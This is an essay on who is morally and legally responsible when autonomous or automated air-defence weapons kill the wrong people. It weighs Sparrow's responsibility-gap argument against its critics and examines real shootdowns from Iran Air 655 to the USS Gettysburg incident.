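Sparrow defends the first premise mainly by appealing to respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died. He also points out that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the criminals. But he accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is responsible. His premise is about weapons for which this is typical, so a single blameless accident in the strait would not make it wrong to have the gun.

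The programmers have two excuses. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyer took on the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

It is harder to decide whether the commander is to blame. An officer who fires long-range artillery knows that some shells will land in the wrong place, and he is responsible when they do. Sparrow thinks this reasoning no longer holds once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence its choices without determining them.

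People could dock the machine's wages, lock it up or destroy it. Sparrow doubts that any of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that would oblige us to apologise if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and its death in battle would be as bad as a soldier's, so the army would lose its reason for building it.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes decisions that his commander does not control, but he is too young to fully understand what killing means, so he cannot properly answer for it. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future. An army could still blame the commander, but it would risk punishing him for something he could not control. Using such a weapon is therefore unfair either to its victims, if nobody is held responsible, or to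 the commander, if he is blamed.

The comparison does not clearly help Sparrow. When a child soldier shoots a villager, most people blame the man who gave him the rifle, and they blame the man more because he knew the child could not understand what he was doing. Sparrow might answer that the man is guilty of arming a child, not of that killing. But this distinction would be a poor defence if the man armed the child to have villagers shot, or did not care whether they were.

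### Does the argument cover a gun with fixed rules?

The captain could not use Sparrow's argument to excuse himself, because Sparrow is writing about weapons that learn, revise their own beliefs and act for reasons of their own. He treats the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007 like artillery, and says that if something with little or no autonomy causes a death, the person who put it there is responsible, if anyone is.

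Sparrow's passage on anti-personnel mines fits badly with this. He says that part of what is wrong with mines is that nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed, although a mine has the simplest fixed rule of all. In a note on weapons of mass destruction, he adds that we normally hold the user responsible for every death, because the user could expect such deaths. By the same test, soldiers who lay mines beside a village are responsible for the villagers the mines kill. The captain's responsibility would then depend on whether he could have expected the gun to fire at a harmless aircraft.

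In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow accepted that the criticisms he had reviewed so far did not rule out autonomous weapons in certain constrained roles against particular sorts of target. A gun that fires only at fast missiles has about as constrained a role as a weapon can have. Sparrow then looked for a deeper objection in the idea of respect.

### Blame along the chain of command

Marcus Schulzke replied to Sparrow in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013). Armed forces divide decisions among many levels, and a soldier's freedom of action depends on orders, training and rules that other people chose. Schulzke argued that if a weapon works within the same hierarchy, its developers and the military and civilian leaders above it share responsibility for what it does.

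Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, supports a similar view with a case from the Iraq war. Steven Green, an American soldier, and several others raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green also killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had let him enlist despite criminal convictions. Before the murders, he told a combat stress team that his only interest was killing Iraqis, but his commanders left him on duty. Schieman blames the commanders for that but does not think Green is any less guilty because of it. He considers an autonomous weapon a sophisticated tool, so all the blame for what it does belongs to people. He also thinks a commander's incompetence can be a moral failing even if she meant well.

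Green's commanders, however, had plenty of evidence about him. The captain would be in their position only if he had something like a file of reports that the gun had nearly fired at airliners. Without such evidence, an inquiry that followed Schulzke's proposal would question more of the people who shared the decisions, but it might find that they had all done their jobs properly, leaving no blame to distribute.

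Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, offers a way to decide who is at fault. Her theory concerns systems that learn, but it also makes sense for the gun. She holds responsible the people who delegated the task, both the person who put the system to work and those who designed, limited and approved it, even if they later lost control of it or could not see what it was doing. They are to blame if they were negligent, or if their purpose did not justify the risk they imposed on others. A captain who expects missiles has a serious purpose, but one who leaves the gun in automatic so that his crew can sleep does not, and on Porter's view he would be to blame even if he had checked the criteria perfectly.

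### Taking responsibility beforehand

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high rank sign a "blank check", agreeing in advance to accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. She would do so in return for the prestige of her office, and nobody would need to show that she had caused the harm. This answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness to the officer, because she would have accepted the responsibility voluntarily.

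An admiral who consents to be held responsible can take on new obligations, but her consent doesn't change what she did. A mother who promises to pay her son's speeding fines owes the money, but she has not driven too fast. In the same way, the admiral could owe the families an apology and her resignation, but a state that imprisoned her for volunteering would be punishing an innocent person. The better argument for the proposal is that it would encourage care before anything goes wrong. An admiral who knows that she will lose her job if the system shoots down an airliner will want to read the test results before she signs. If she signs without reading them, she is at fault for her own negligence.

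Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman argued more generally in *Responsibility Practices in Robotic Warfare* (2014) that the technology alone does not determine whether anybody will be responsible for a weapon. People make, and can change, the arrangements for who has to check it, report on it and answer for it. Filler made a similar claim in 2026, that gaps in responsibility come from institutions' choices.

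They are right about the future. Suppose the navy orders an officer to compare the engagement criteria with civil air traffic every month. Noticing that the speed and height limits overlap badly with civil traffic, which was nobody's job before, is now hers, and if she never looks, she is to blame for what follows. But the navy cannot assign responsibility retrospectively, and if it gave her the job only after the deaths, it would just be making her a scapegoat.

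### How much risk people tolerate

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) deny that there is a responsibility gap and think the crucial question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly. They use the idea of a tolerance level for engineered systems, which is roughly how often a system may fail before somebody has done wrong.

Engineers might build a sea wall to withstand everything except a storm that comes once in 200 years. The builders or inspectors are probably to blame if it collapses in an ordinary winter, but not if it collapses in a 200-year storm. In that case, anyone who thinks the wall should have been stronger has a complaint against the council that chose the standard. Simpson and Müller conclude that the public has a responsibility to regulate how manufacturers design and make autonomous weapons.

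A navy could apply this to its guns. Suppose the government allows one shooting at a harmless aircraft for every 10,000 hours in automatic mode, and each of the fleet's 50 ships uses that mode for 20 hours a year. The fleet accumulates 1,000 hours a year, so the government accepts about one such shooting per decade. If the guns exactly meet this standard, there is a 26% chance of at least one shooting in the first three years, so an early accident is weak evidence that anything is wrong. Two in the first year would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is about 0.5%.

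The acceptable level of risk is hard to set. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson insists that autonomous weapons must put non-combatants at less risk than armed forces without such weapons would, and that the risk must be as low as technology allows. He says armed forces must not make themselves safer by increasing the danger to people who are not liable to attack. The captain's gun may well fail this test, since the passengers would probably have survived if he had left it in manual mode.

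### Controlling an outcome without predicting it

The third of Sparrow's premises, about the commander, is the target of Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*. He defines control fairly strictly. A person has control over whether an outcome x occurs if there is an order she can give such that

- if she gave it, x would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if she did not give it, x would not occur in any of them.

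A commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a particular lorry. She controlled whether a drone was out there that might bomb something, but not whether it bombed that lorry, because in slightly different circumstances it would have found another lorry or none. Himmelreich calls the presence of a drone that might bomb something a probabilistic outcome, and thinks control over it is enough to meet the control condition. He compares her with a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. Nobody would excuse the killer for being unable to control which captive dies.

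The killer's case is easier to judge than the drone commander's because the killer's victim is certain to exist: somebody will die. Once a drone is flying, it will trivially hit either some target or none, so the commander controls this outcome only by deciding whether to send the drone. Everyone who uses a risky machine has that much control. Himmelreich does show that the commander cannot claim she had no control over anything relevant, but whether she is to blame then depends on what she knew about the risk, a question he mostly sets aside.

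The captain in the strait lacked knowledge, but he had more control than the drone's commander because his gun followed fixed rules and would have fired at the same contact in every similar situation.

Himmelreich also describes a mountain rescue. An injured climber will die without help, and the leader sends her rangers to fetch him although everyone knows the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The leader has to explain her decision and perhaps apologise, but she is not to blame unless she was reckless or negligent. This distinction between being answerable and being to blame considerably weakens Sparrow's argument. He defends his first premise on the grounds that relatives should learn who was responsible and why, but this seems to require only that somebody can answer to them.

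### Making the state pay

Sparrow considers the programmer, the commander and the machine, but not the state that bought the weapon. In *War Torts* (2016), the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons. She accepts that such a weapon could do something that looks like a war crime, such as shooting down a passenger jet, without anybody having acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case nobody could be convicted. The state's liability would resemble liability for a tort, a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer pays compensation instead of going to prison. In 2022 she extended the idea to lawful acts of war that harm civilians. This could help families like those in the strait, because a navy that shoots down an aircraft through a reasonable mistake may not have broken any rule.

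Under such a scheme, the families would not have to wait years for an inquiry to decide who was to blame. A rich state might come to treat the payments as a routine expense, though that would depend largely on who paid. If the money came out of the budget for naval guns, the officers who manage it would have a reason to review the engagement criteria.

Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation such as a navy can itself be to blame. Neta Crawford, a political scientist, thinks armed forces can be moral agents. Devitt, who proposed advance control directives, adopts this view in a separate chapter on civilian harm, but mentions the objection that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. A navy can at least hold an inquiry, admit what it did and change its rules, which is a large part of what we want from a guilty person.

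The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, also relies on collective and institutional responsibility. He would prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop, but accept some with a human on the loop under restrictive conditions. In his earlier work, he treats a group's responsibility as the responsibility its members jointly bear for what they do together. This idea is more useful to an inquiry than blaming the navy as a whole, because investigators still have to name the members and find out what each one did.

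### Decision aids and a human in the loop

Keeping a human in the loop does not necessarily solve the problem. Sparrow pointed out in 2007 that a fighter pilot may fire because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile, and he asked whether the pilot is still responsible if the computer is wrong. Simpson imagines a future version of the Phalanx that has to hit 1,000 drones in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the shots, with no chance to judge any of the targets. Simpson thinks it would be exploitative to hold her liable for mistakes, and the same is true of the sailor in the strait, who had one target but only a few seconds.

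Simpson makes the more surprising claim that even with hours to decide, a commander cannot use her training to tell a computer's brilliant plan from a foolish one, because the plan is valuable precisely when it departs from what her training taught her. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Experts thought its 37th move in the second game was bad, and the program estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Later commentators thought the move had won the game. Simpson expects military planning software to give similar advice, such as sending tanks into a town where an experienced officer would send infantry.

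Simpson does not blame a commander who follows the approved procedure if the plan ends in disaster. In his view, responsibility moves to the people who tested and authorised the software. If the risk was proportionate, they may not be to blame either, so there can be what he calls a blameworthiness gap even though a human made the decision. He also excuses the commander when the software recommends something quite ordinary, and adds that a successful commander would no longer deserve praise.

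This goes too far, because a commander with hours to decide often has information the software lacks. If it recommends shelling a building and she has just heard that children are sheltering there, following the approved procedure will not excuse her. She may be unable to follow the reasoning behind a surprising plan, but she can still ask how many civilians live along the route. It would be more plausible to excuse her only for errors she could not reasonably have discovered.

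Devitt is more worried that people will blame operators who should be excused. Armed forces can put good soldiers in positions where they lack both the knowledge and the control that fair blame requires. She expects society to punish these soldiers anyway, while the people who built and maintained the system go unpunished.

### Three versions of the strait

Whether anybody is to blame for the passengers' deaths depends on details the story has so far left open. In the first version, an officer ashore had the local air routes on her desk when she set the criteria but never checked the criteria against them, and the fleet told the captain that she had.

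In the second version, the criteria were sound and should have excluded the aircraft because it was too high. But a software fault occasionally gave one object the height of another when their tracks crossed on the radar, and that happened here. The programmers had tested the software thoroughly for two years without seeing this fault.

In the third version, everything worked and everyone was careful. The enemy had slow missiles as well as fast ones and was likely to fire many together, so the crew could not have checked each contact. Staff ashore had studied the traffic for a year and narrowed the criteria as far as they safely could. They told the captain to expect a harmless aircraft to meet the criteria once in every 20,000 hours, which is a 1 in 60,000 chance for a 20-minute passage, but one did so during this passage.

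In the table, a person has control if they had the authority to make a decision that would have prevented the deaths, and had time to think about it. A person has knowledge if they knew, or should have known, that the gun might fire at a harmless aircraft in the way it did.

| | Careless criteria | Hidden software fault | Bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | Control only | Control only | Control and knowledge |
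| Staff ashore | Control and knowledge | Control only | Control and knowledge |
| Programmers | Neither | Control only | Neither |
| Sailor at the console | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| The gun's computer | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Who is to blame? | The officer ashore | Nobody | Nobody |

When the criteria are careless, there is no responsibility gap, because the officer ashore is to blame. She could have found the problem in an afternoon, and she is not excused by being far away or never having heard of this ship. The captain has an excuse because he relied on an assurance he had no reason to doubt. If the criteria had arrived without any mention of civil aircraft, he should have asked, and he would share the blame. Even then, carelessness alone would probably not support a conviction for a war crime.

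The hidden fault is harder to judge. If the manufacturer had skipped a standard test of crossing tracks to meet a deadline, its managers would be to blame, but in this version it had not. Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case where something that can act but cannot bear responsibility does a thing, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same would have been. The last condition seems to be met, because a lieutenant who had the right height in front of him and carelessly wrote down another aircraft's would be to blame.

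The first part fits badly, because it requires something that forms beliefs and makes decisions. A gun with fixed rules that mixes up two numbers is more like a boiler that bursts, and when a boiler bursts despite careful maintenance, we call it an accident. Someone who thinks the gun really acts would have to call the case a gap. Either way, the navy has to repair the software, and the families are owed an explanation and compensation. The families may also want somebody to be punished when nobody deserves it, which John Danaher has called a "retribution gap".

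In the bad-luck version, the captain and the staff had control and knowledge but are still not to blame, because they were justified in taking the risk. Say there were ten people on the aircraft and the chance of an attack was 1 in 50. Say also that, if an attack came, automatic mode made it 10 percentage points less likely that a missile would get through and kill 30 sailors. On average, using automatic mode for the passage saves 0.06 sailors and kills about 0.00017 passengers, so it prevents about 360 deaths for each one it causes. The captain can explain this to the families, as the leader of the mountain rescue can explain her decision. A careful lieutenant with the same information might also have fired, and he would have had the same excuse.

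Under Simpson's rule against making one's own forces safer by putting non-combatants at greater risk, even this captain acted wrongly. That seems too strict. An ambulance driver who hurries to a dying patient also puts pedestrians at greater risk for someone else's benefit, and we allow it if the added risk is small and the driver is careful. The rule is more persuasive when the risk to non-combatants is large or when the armed forces could easily have avoided it.

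### Small faults, accidents and true gaps

Often there is some fault but no obvious culprit. Suppose two officers set the speed and height limits separately, and a third approves both on a busy afternoon without checking them together. The captain once heard a colleague mention light aircraft in the strait, but he forgets to ask about them. Each of them did something slightly wrong, but nothing that seems bad enough to match the deaths. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it can easily look like a responsibility gap.

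There is no gap in responsibility here, because an inquiry can tell each of them what he or she should have done. The deaths were not an accident either. Devitt reports that Crawford distinguishes genuine accidents from harm that results from an armed force's own rules, procedures and training, and that Crawford thinks people often mistake such harm for an accident. If the navy makes that mistake, it may leave the same speed and height limits in every other ship's gun, but if it recognises that four small omissions combined to cause the deaths, it will change the limits and probably the procedure for approving them.

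There can also be responsibility gaps that have little to do with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. After the hidden fault, it may be acceptable that nobody is culpable. But if the manufacturer keeps its software secret, public accountability fails because citizens cannot find out why their navy killed the people on a plane. Active responsibility concerns whether people recognise their duty to prevent harm. If no officer thinks it is her job to collect reports of near misses, it is missing even before anybody dies.

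The most plausible case of a true responsibility gap involves a gun that relies on a learned classifier. The engineers would have tested the program well, and the navy would have good reason to trust it. The program then classifies an aircraft as a missile, although any competent lieutenant would notice that it is turning gently towards an airfield. A lieutenant who made that mistake would be to blame, but the program cannot be blamed, and nobody who built or deployed it could have foreseen this error. If the classification counts as an action by the program, the case meets Himmelreich's definition.

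Even then, the captain and the staff chose to rely on a program they knew would sometimes be wrong, and they have to justify that choice. The gap in responsibility concerns only the particular mistake. When a part falls off a well-maintained airliner and kills a woman in her garden, her family should receive an explanation and compensation, but there may be nobody to blame, and few people conclude that airlines should stop flying. Sparrow could reply that war is different because armies set out to kill people. That is a good reason to require that somebody be responsible for every death an army intends, but a weaker one when a gun meant to shoot down missiles hits an aircraft that nobody wanted to harm.

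## Who was held responsible when air defences shot down the wrong aircraft?

Official inquiries have had to decide who was to blame when air defences shot down the wrong aircraft. An account of blame has to begin with how the weapon came to fire, because a crew misled by its computer is in a different position from a crew whose computer fires by itself. News reports often describe these accidents as failures of automation, which does not distinguish between the two cases.

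### USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air flight 655 to Dubai took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser hit the Airbus and killed all 290 people on board.

The crew fired the missiles that shot down Iran Air Flight 655, although the ship's Aegis system can fire without further orders if the crew have set it to do so. Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key himself, and the sailor at the missile console asked an officer to confirm the order before pressing the button that authorised firing. The ship also had two automatic Phalanx guns, which did not fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing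 of Iran Air Flight 655*, recorded that one was out of order and the other was in automatic with a "hold fire" on.

Investigators compared the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes. The crew had believed that an F-14 fighter was diving at them, but the tapes showed an airliner climbing steadily inside its airway and sending the civilian identification code that the airport had given it.

The crew believed the airliner was a fighter because of a single reply to the ship's coded radio question. The operator of the identification equipment sets the distance from which it receives replies. He selected the airliner on his screen as it left the airport. The on-screen marker then followed the airliner out to sea, but for almost 90 seconds the equipment stayed set to the area around the airport. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there, since the weather that day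 carried radio signals unusually far. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague gave the airliner's symbol that label on a large display.

It is less clear why the crew thought the aircraft was diving. A sailor who coordinated tactical information called out falling altitudes, reportedly yelling by the end, although his readout would have shown the aircraft climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed these reports on without checking his own readout. The airliner was at about 3,900 m when the ship fired its first missile, but the crew later reported that it had been at 2,400 m and descending. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure they know what is happening misread whatever does not fit.

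The crew of the Vincennes had some chances to discover the mistake. A sailor checked the flight schedule but missed the flight. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure. An officer jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 33 km away, judged the same aircraft harmless. The Vincennes broadcast warnings that did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to listen to the emergency frequency.

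Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away. He waited because his crew had detected no radar signals from it, and fired when it was about 10 nautical miles away. By then he had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes. In that time one of his guns jammed during the fight with the boats, and the ship turned so sharply that books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

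Fogarty concluded that nobody in the US Navy had been negligent or culpable and recommended no discipline. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, agreed about Captain Rogers but sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure for not checking what he told Rogers. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended withdrawing the letter. He did not think the officer culpable, and he said such letters are supposed to be private, which so much publicity had made nearly impossible. The defence secretary agreed.

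Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. A White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988) said the accident ultimately resulted from the Iran-Iraq war. Crowe had at first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared those claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted both.

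Rogers received a medal in 1990 for his period in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability, as part of a settlement with Iran. It paid even though its own inquiry had found nobody at fault, and Crootof later proposed a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons.

Fogarty also wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the computer's information, he might not have fired. That is plausible, because the computer had the right altitude and the crew had the wrong one. But automatic fire would not necessarily have been safer. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. If the crew had given it a rule to fire at any unidentified contact that kept approaching, it could have measured the airliner's speed and height perfectly and still destroyed it, as the gun in the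 strait did.

The report's finding that Aegis "functioned as designed" is generous, because equipment can work as its designers intended and still make a mistake easy. The report also recommends changing the design so that the large displays could show altitude and the identification equipment would keep receiving signals from whichever aircraft the operator had selected.

The report is also lenient towards the officers. Rogers had little time to check anything himself, but his adviser needed only to glance at the screen in front of him. The adviser was under great stress and trusted experienced colleagues, so his fault may have been small, but Crist's letter seems closer to the truth than the finding that nobody was at fault.

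### Hew's argument about symbols

The Vincennes crew were working from symbols on screens. In *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* (2017), Patrick Hew, an Australian government defence scientist, asked whether working this way can undermine a commander's moral agency, so that the commander no longer deserves praise or blame for his actions. Hew starts from the Chinese Room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980.

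Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a closed room. Cards with Chinese symbols come in through a slot, and he uses an English rulebook to decide which cards to send out. His answers match those of a Chinese speaker, but he does not understand them. Searle concluded that a computer that runs the right program need not understand anything either.

Hew replaces the man with a commander, the cards with symbols on a radar display, and the output slot with a control panel. Suppose the commander follows a rule such as "if the triangle enters the circle, press the button", and never thinks about what the triangle stands for. Hew accepts that somebody who only matches symbols lacks a mind, and he thinks moral agency requires more than a mind. He concludes that this commander is not a moral agent. Otherwise, he argues, we would have to count mousetraps and thermostats as moral agents.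 He compares the case to Aristotle's account of compulsion, in which an act is compulsory if its cause lies outside the person and he contributes nothing to it. Here the cause is a rulebook that somebody else wrote.

The argument reaches its conclusion too quickly here. The man in the room does not understand Chinese, but he has a mind and knows he is sorting cards. A commander who presses the button by rote normally knows it launches a missile, and he can refuse to press it. If he never asks what the triangle stands for, he can be blamed for not asking. The argument works better for a commander who does not know he is controlling a weapon, for example because he believes the display is showing an exercise.

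Hew's second condition is that a commander must be able to find out whether the symbols are true. A video camera shows roughly what a person would see if he were there, but a radar uses a program to infer that an object exists, and the inference can be wrong. So the commander needs a way to check that the sensor is working and that his crew are using it in conditions in which it has been tested. Aristotle thought we may blame a drunk man for his ignorance because he could have stayed sober. Similarly, Hew would hold a commander accountable if he could have checked a sensor and did not. If the designers gave him no means to check, Hew thinks they have made it impossible for him to act as a moral agent.

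This condition captures something important, but a commander whose screen shows false information is arguably still a moral agent with a good excuse, like a driver whose speedometer reads too low. The distinction matters because the commander would still owe people an explanation, and he would be to blame if he used the equipment again after learning of the fault.

Hew first suspected that the control room of the Vincennes had made its crew process information purely as symbols. He dropped this idea as nearly impossible to diagnose, since that would have required knowing what the crew were thinking. He concluded only that people and machines handled some of the information this way as they passed it between them.

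One example is the F-14 reply, which appeared next to the airliner's symbol on the display. The crew therefore linked it to the airliner, although it had probably come from an aircraft at the airport. The other example is the airliner's number, which the ships' computers changed from 4474 to 4131. According to his memoir, which Hew cites, Captain Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. He meant the aircraft coming towards him, but by then the number belonged to another aircraft, far away over the Gulf of Oman, that was descending and speeding up. At least one member of the crew seems to have typed in the number and read out the answer.

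The tapes partly support this account. Fogarty's timeline shows that an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the missiles hit. That aircraft was about 200 km away and flying at 448 knots. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, but the ship's crew later reported 445. Fogarty did not connect the 448 and 445 figures. He also explained at least one operator's memory of a low altitude differently, saying the operator had read the altitude after the missile struck, as the wreck fell.

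Even if Hew is right about both examples, they do not show that Rogers had lost his moral agency, and Hew does not claim they do. The crew are accountable under his second condition because they had the means to check. The adviser had the correct altitude in front of him, and the operator could have reset the identification equipment by hand.

Hew also admits that his conditions can rule out moral agency but not establish it. He says that if a commander did lose moral agency, some of the responsibility might pass to the people who designed or authorised the system, but that there is no agreed way to divide that responsibility among them.

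### Two Patriot shootings in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews carried out 11 engagements. Nine successfully defended against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first of these aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry by a Royal Air Force board. The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They launched a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

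The crew decided to fire. The summary describes the battery as "operating autonomously", but this means that it was cut off from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The Tornado is the closest real counterpart to the aircraft in the strait. It had just begun descending towards an airfield, and its identification equipment was not responding, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The programmers had written very broad classification criteria to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a descending aircraft could meet those criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

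The board also criticised how the army had prepared the crew, who had learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered generic threats and gave little attention to recognising false alarms. FlightGlobal reported that the crew were newly trained and that the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before, which is unlikely to have made them more sceptical of the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

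The board found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, and it named no culprit in its published summary. Ivor Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The contributory factors included the criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the missing identification codes at the battery, the fault in the Tornado, and air routes planned without regard to where the Patriots were. Most of these came from decisions people had made well before the crew saw the symbol.

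The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying over central Iraq on 2 April. The Patriot system reported a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers "to ready" while the batteries were in automatic. The computer then fired, and White died. The other Patriot shooting was not automatic.

The officer had given the final order without meaning to. It would be harsh to blame the officer for the whole result, but wrong to say that nobody had a part in it. Somebody chose that combination of settings, and somebody should have made sure the officers understood it. Apparently, nobody faced a court martial over either shooting.

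The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, the board found that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor aircraft-identification equipment and the difficulty of combining Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The board pointed out that about 60 Patriot units had watched some 41,000 friendly flights. With so many opportunities for error, even a very unlikely mistake could be expected to happen.

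Hawley, the army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. A general who ran the army's air-defence school described the crews' job to him as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley thinks the crews trusted the system without good reason, and he traces this to how the army trained and organised them. They practised drills until they could do them quickly, but they had little practice in working out when the computer was wrong.

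His account makes it difficult to blame the Tornado's crew. An operator may be at fault if she ignores her training and trusts the machine too much, but she has a fairly good excuse if her instructors taught her to trust it. In that case, we would blame the instructors first. Her excuse would be weaker if she had seen the computer make the same mistake before.

The Tornado case also shows why giving operators a greater role might not help by itself. The crew that shot down the aircraft already had the power to hold fire. They needed a reason to doubt the symbol on their screen and enough information to act on that doubt, which a headquarters with a wider view of the airspace might have given them.

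### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla, a South African army training area, killed nine soldiers and wounded 14 others during an exercise. Some news reports described the computerised gun as a robot that had turned on its crew.

South Africa's defence ministry later said that a small pin had sheared in the mechanism that turns the gun, causing the gun to swing round while it was firing. The ministry blamed the manufacturer. Its finding does not suggest that a computer mistook the soldiers for a target. If it is right, the relevant questions were whether the manufacturer had made the pin strong enough and whether anybody should have noticed that it was wearing out.

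The Lohatla accident is weak evidence about the dangers of autonomous weapons, though it is often listed among them. Better target recognition would not have saved anybody, and neither would requiring a human to approve each target. A physical stop that kept the barrels from turning towards the other guns might have saved lives.

### Flight 752 and the trial in Tehran

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were on alert for a counterattack. A few hours later, a short-range missile unit of the Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at a Ukraine International Airlines flight leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied for three days that it had shot the aircraft down.

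The operator of the Russian-made Tor missile system decided to fire. Iran's civil aviation authority found that the crew had not realigned the unit properly after moving it, so its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran therefore appeared to be approaching the city from the south-west. The operator's message to his command centre did not get through, and he fired without the permission his procedures required.

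This case fits Hew's second condition better than the Vincennes does, because the direction on the screen was false and the operator had no reason to doubt it unless he doubted the alignment. But the designers had not hidden the truth from him, and the unit's crew could have checked the alignment against a known landmark. Hew's comparison with the drunk man therefore seems more apt than one with a commander whose equipment left him helpless.

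In April 2023 a military court in Tehran sentenced the commander of the missile unit to 13 years in prison and nine other members of the armed forces to between one and three years. Iran offered $150,000 to the family of each victim. Many families rejected the trial as an attempt to protect senior officials. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice.

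The commander probably deserved some punishment. If he was required to wait for permission and had no good reason to think the aircraft was about to attack him, he exceeded his authority. But somebody far above him had left the airspace open to airliners on a night when Iran expected an attack. Closing it for a few hours would have protected the passengers even from a unit with the wrong bearings and a failed radio link. A fair inquiry would have examined the decision to leave the airspace open at least as closely as the commander's decision to fire.

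### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the American ships, and the cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile. Both airmen ejected and survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that a second missile then passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18.

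The ship had Aegis, but the navy's investigation treats the shot as the captain's own decision. His equipment was in poor condition. The identification system that should have recognised the jets as friendly had failed several times during the voyage, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The data link that shares aircraft positions kept dropping out. The crew had reduced their radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

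People outside the control room also contributed. The cruiser was in charge of the whole group's air defence, but it had operated with the carrier on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew had not helped plan that day's air strikes. Some sailors did not hear or did not act on calls to cease fire. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the navy has a code word, "bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw what was happening too late to use it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of cohesion across the group, joint training, and "forceful backup", meaning that the captain's subordinates did not challenge him firmly enough.

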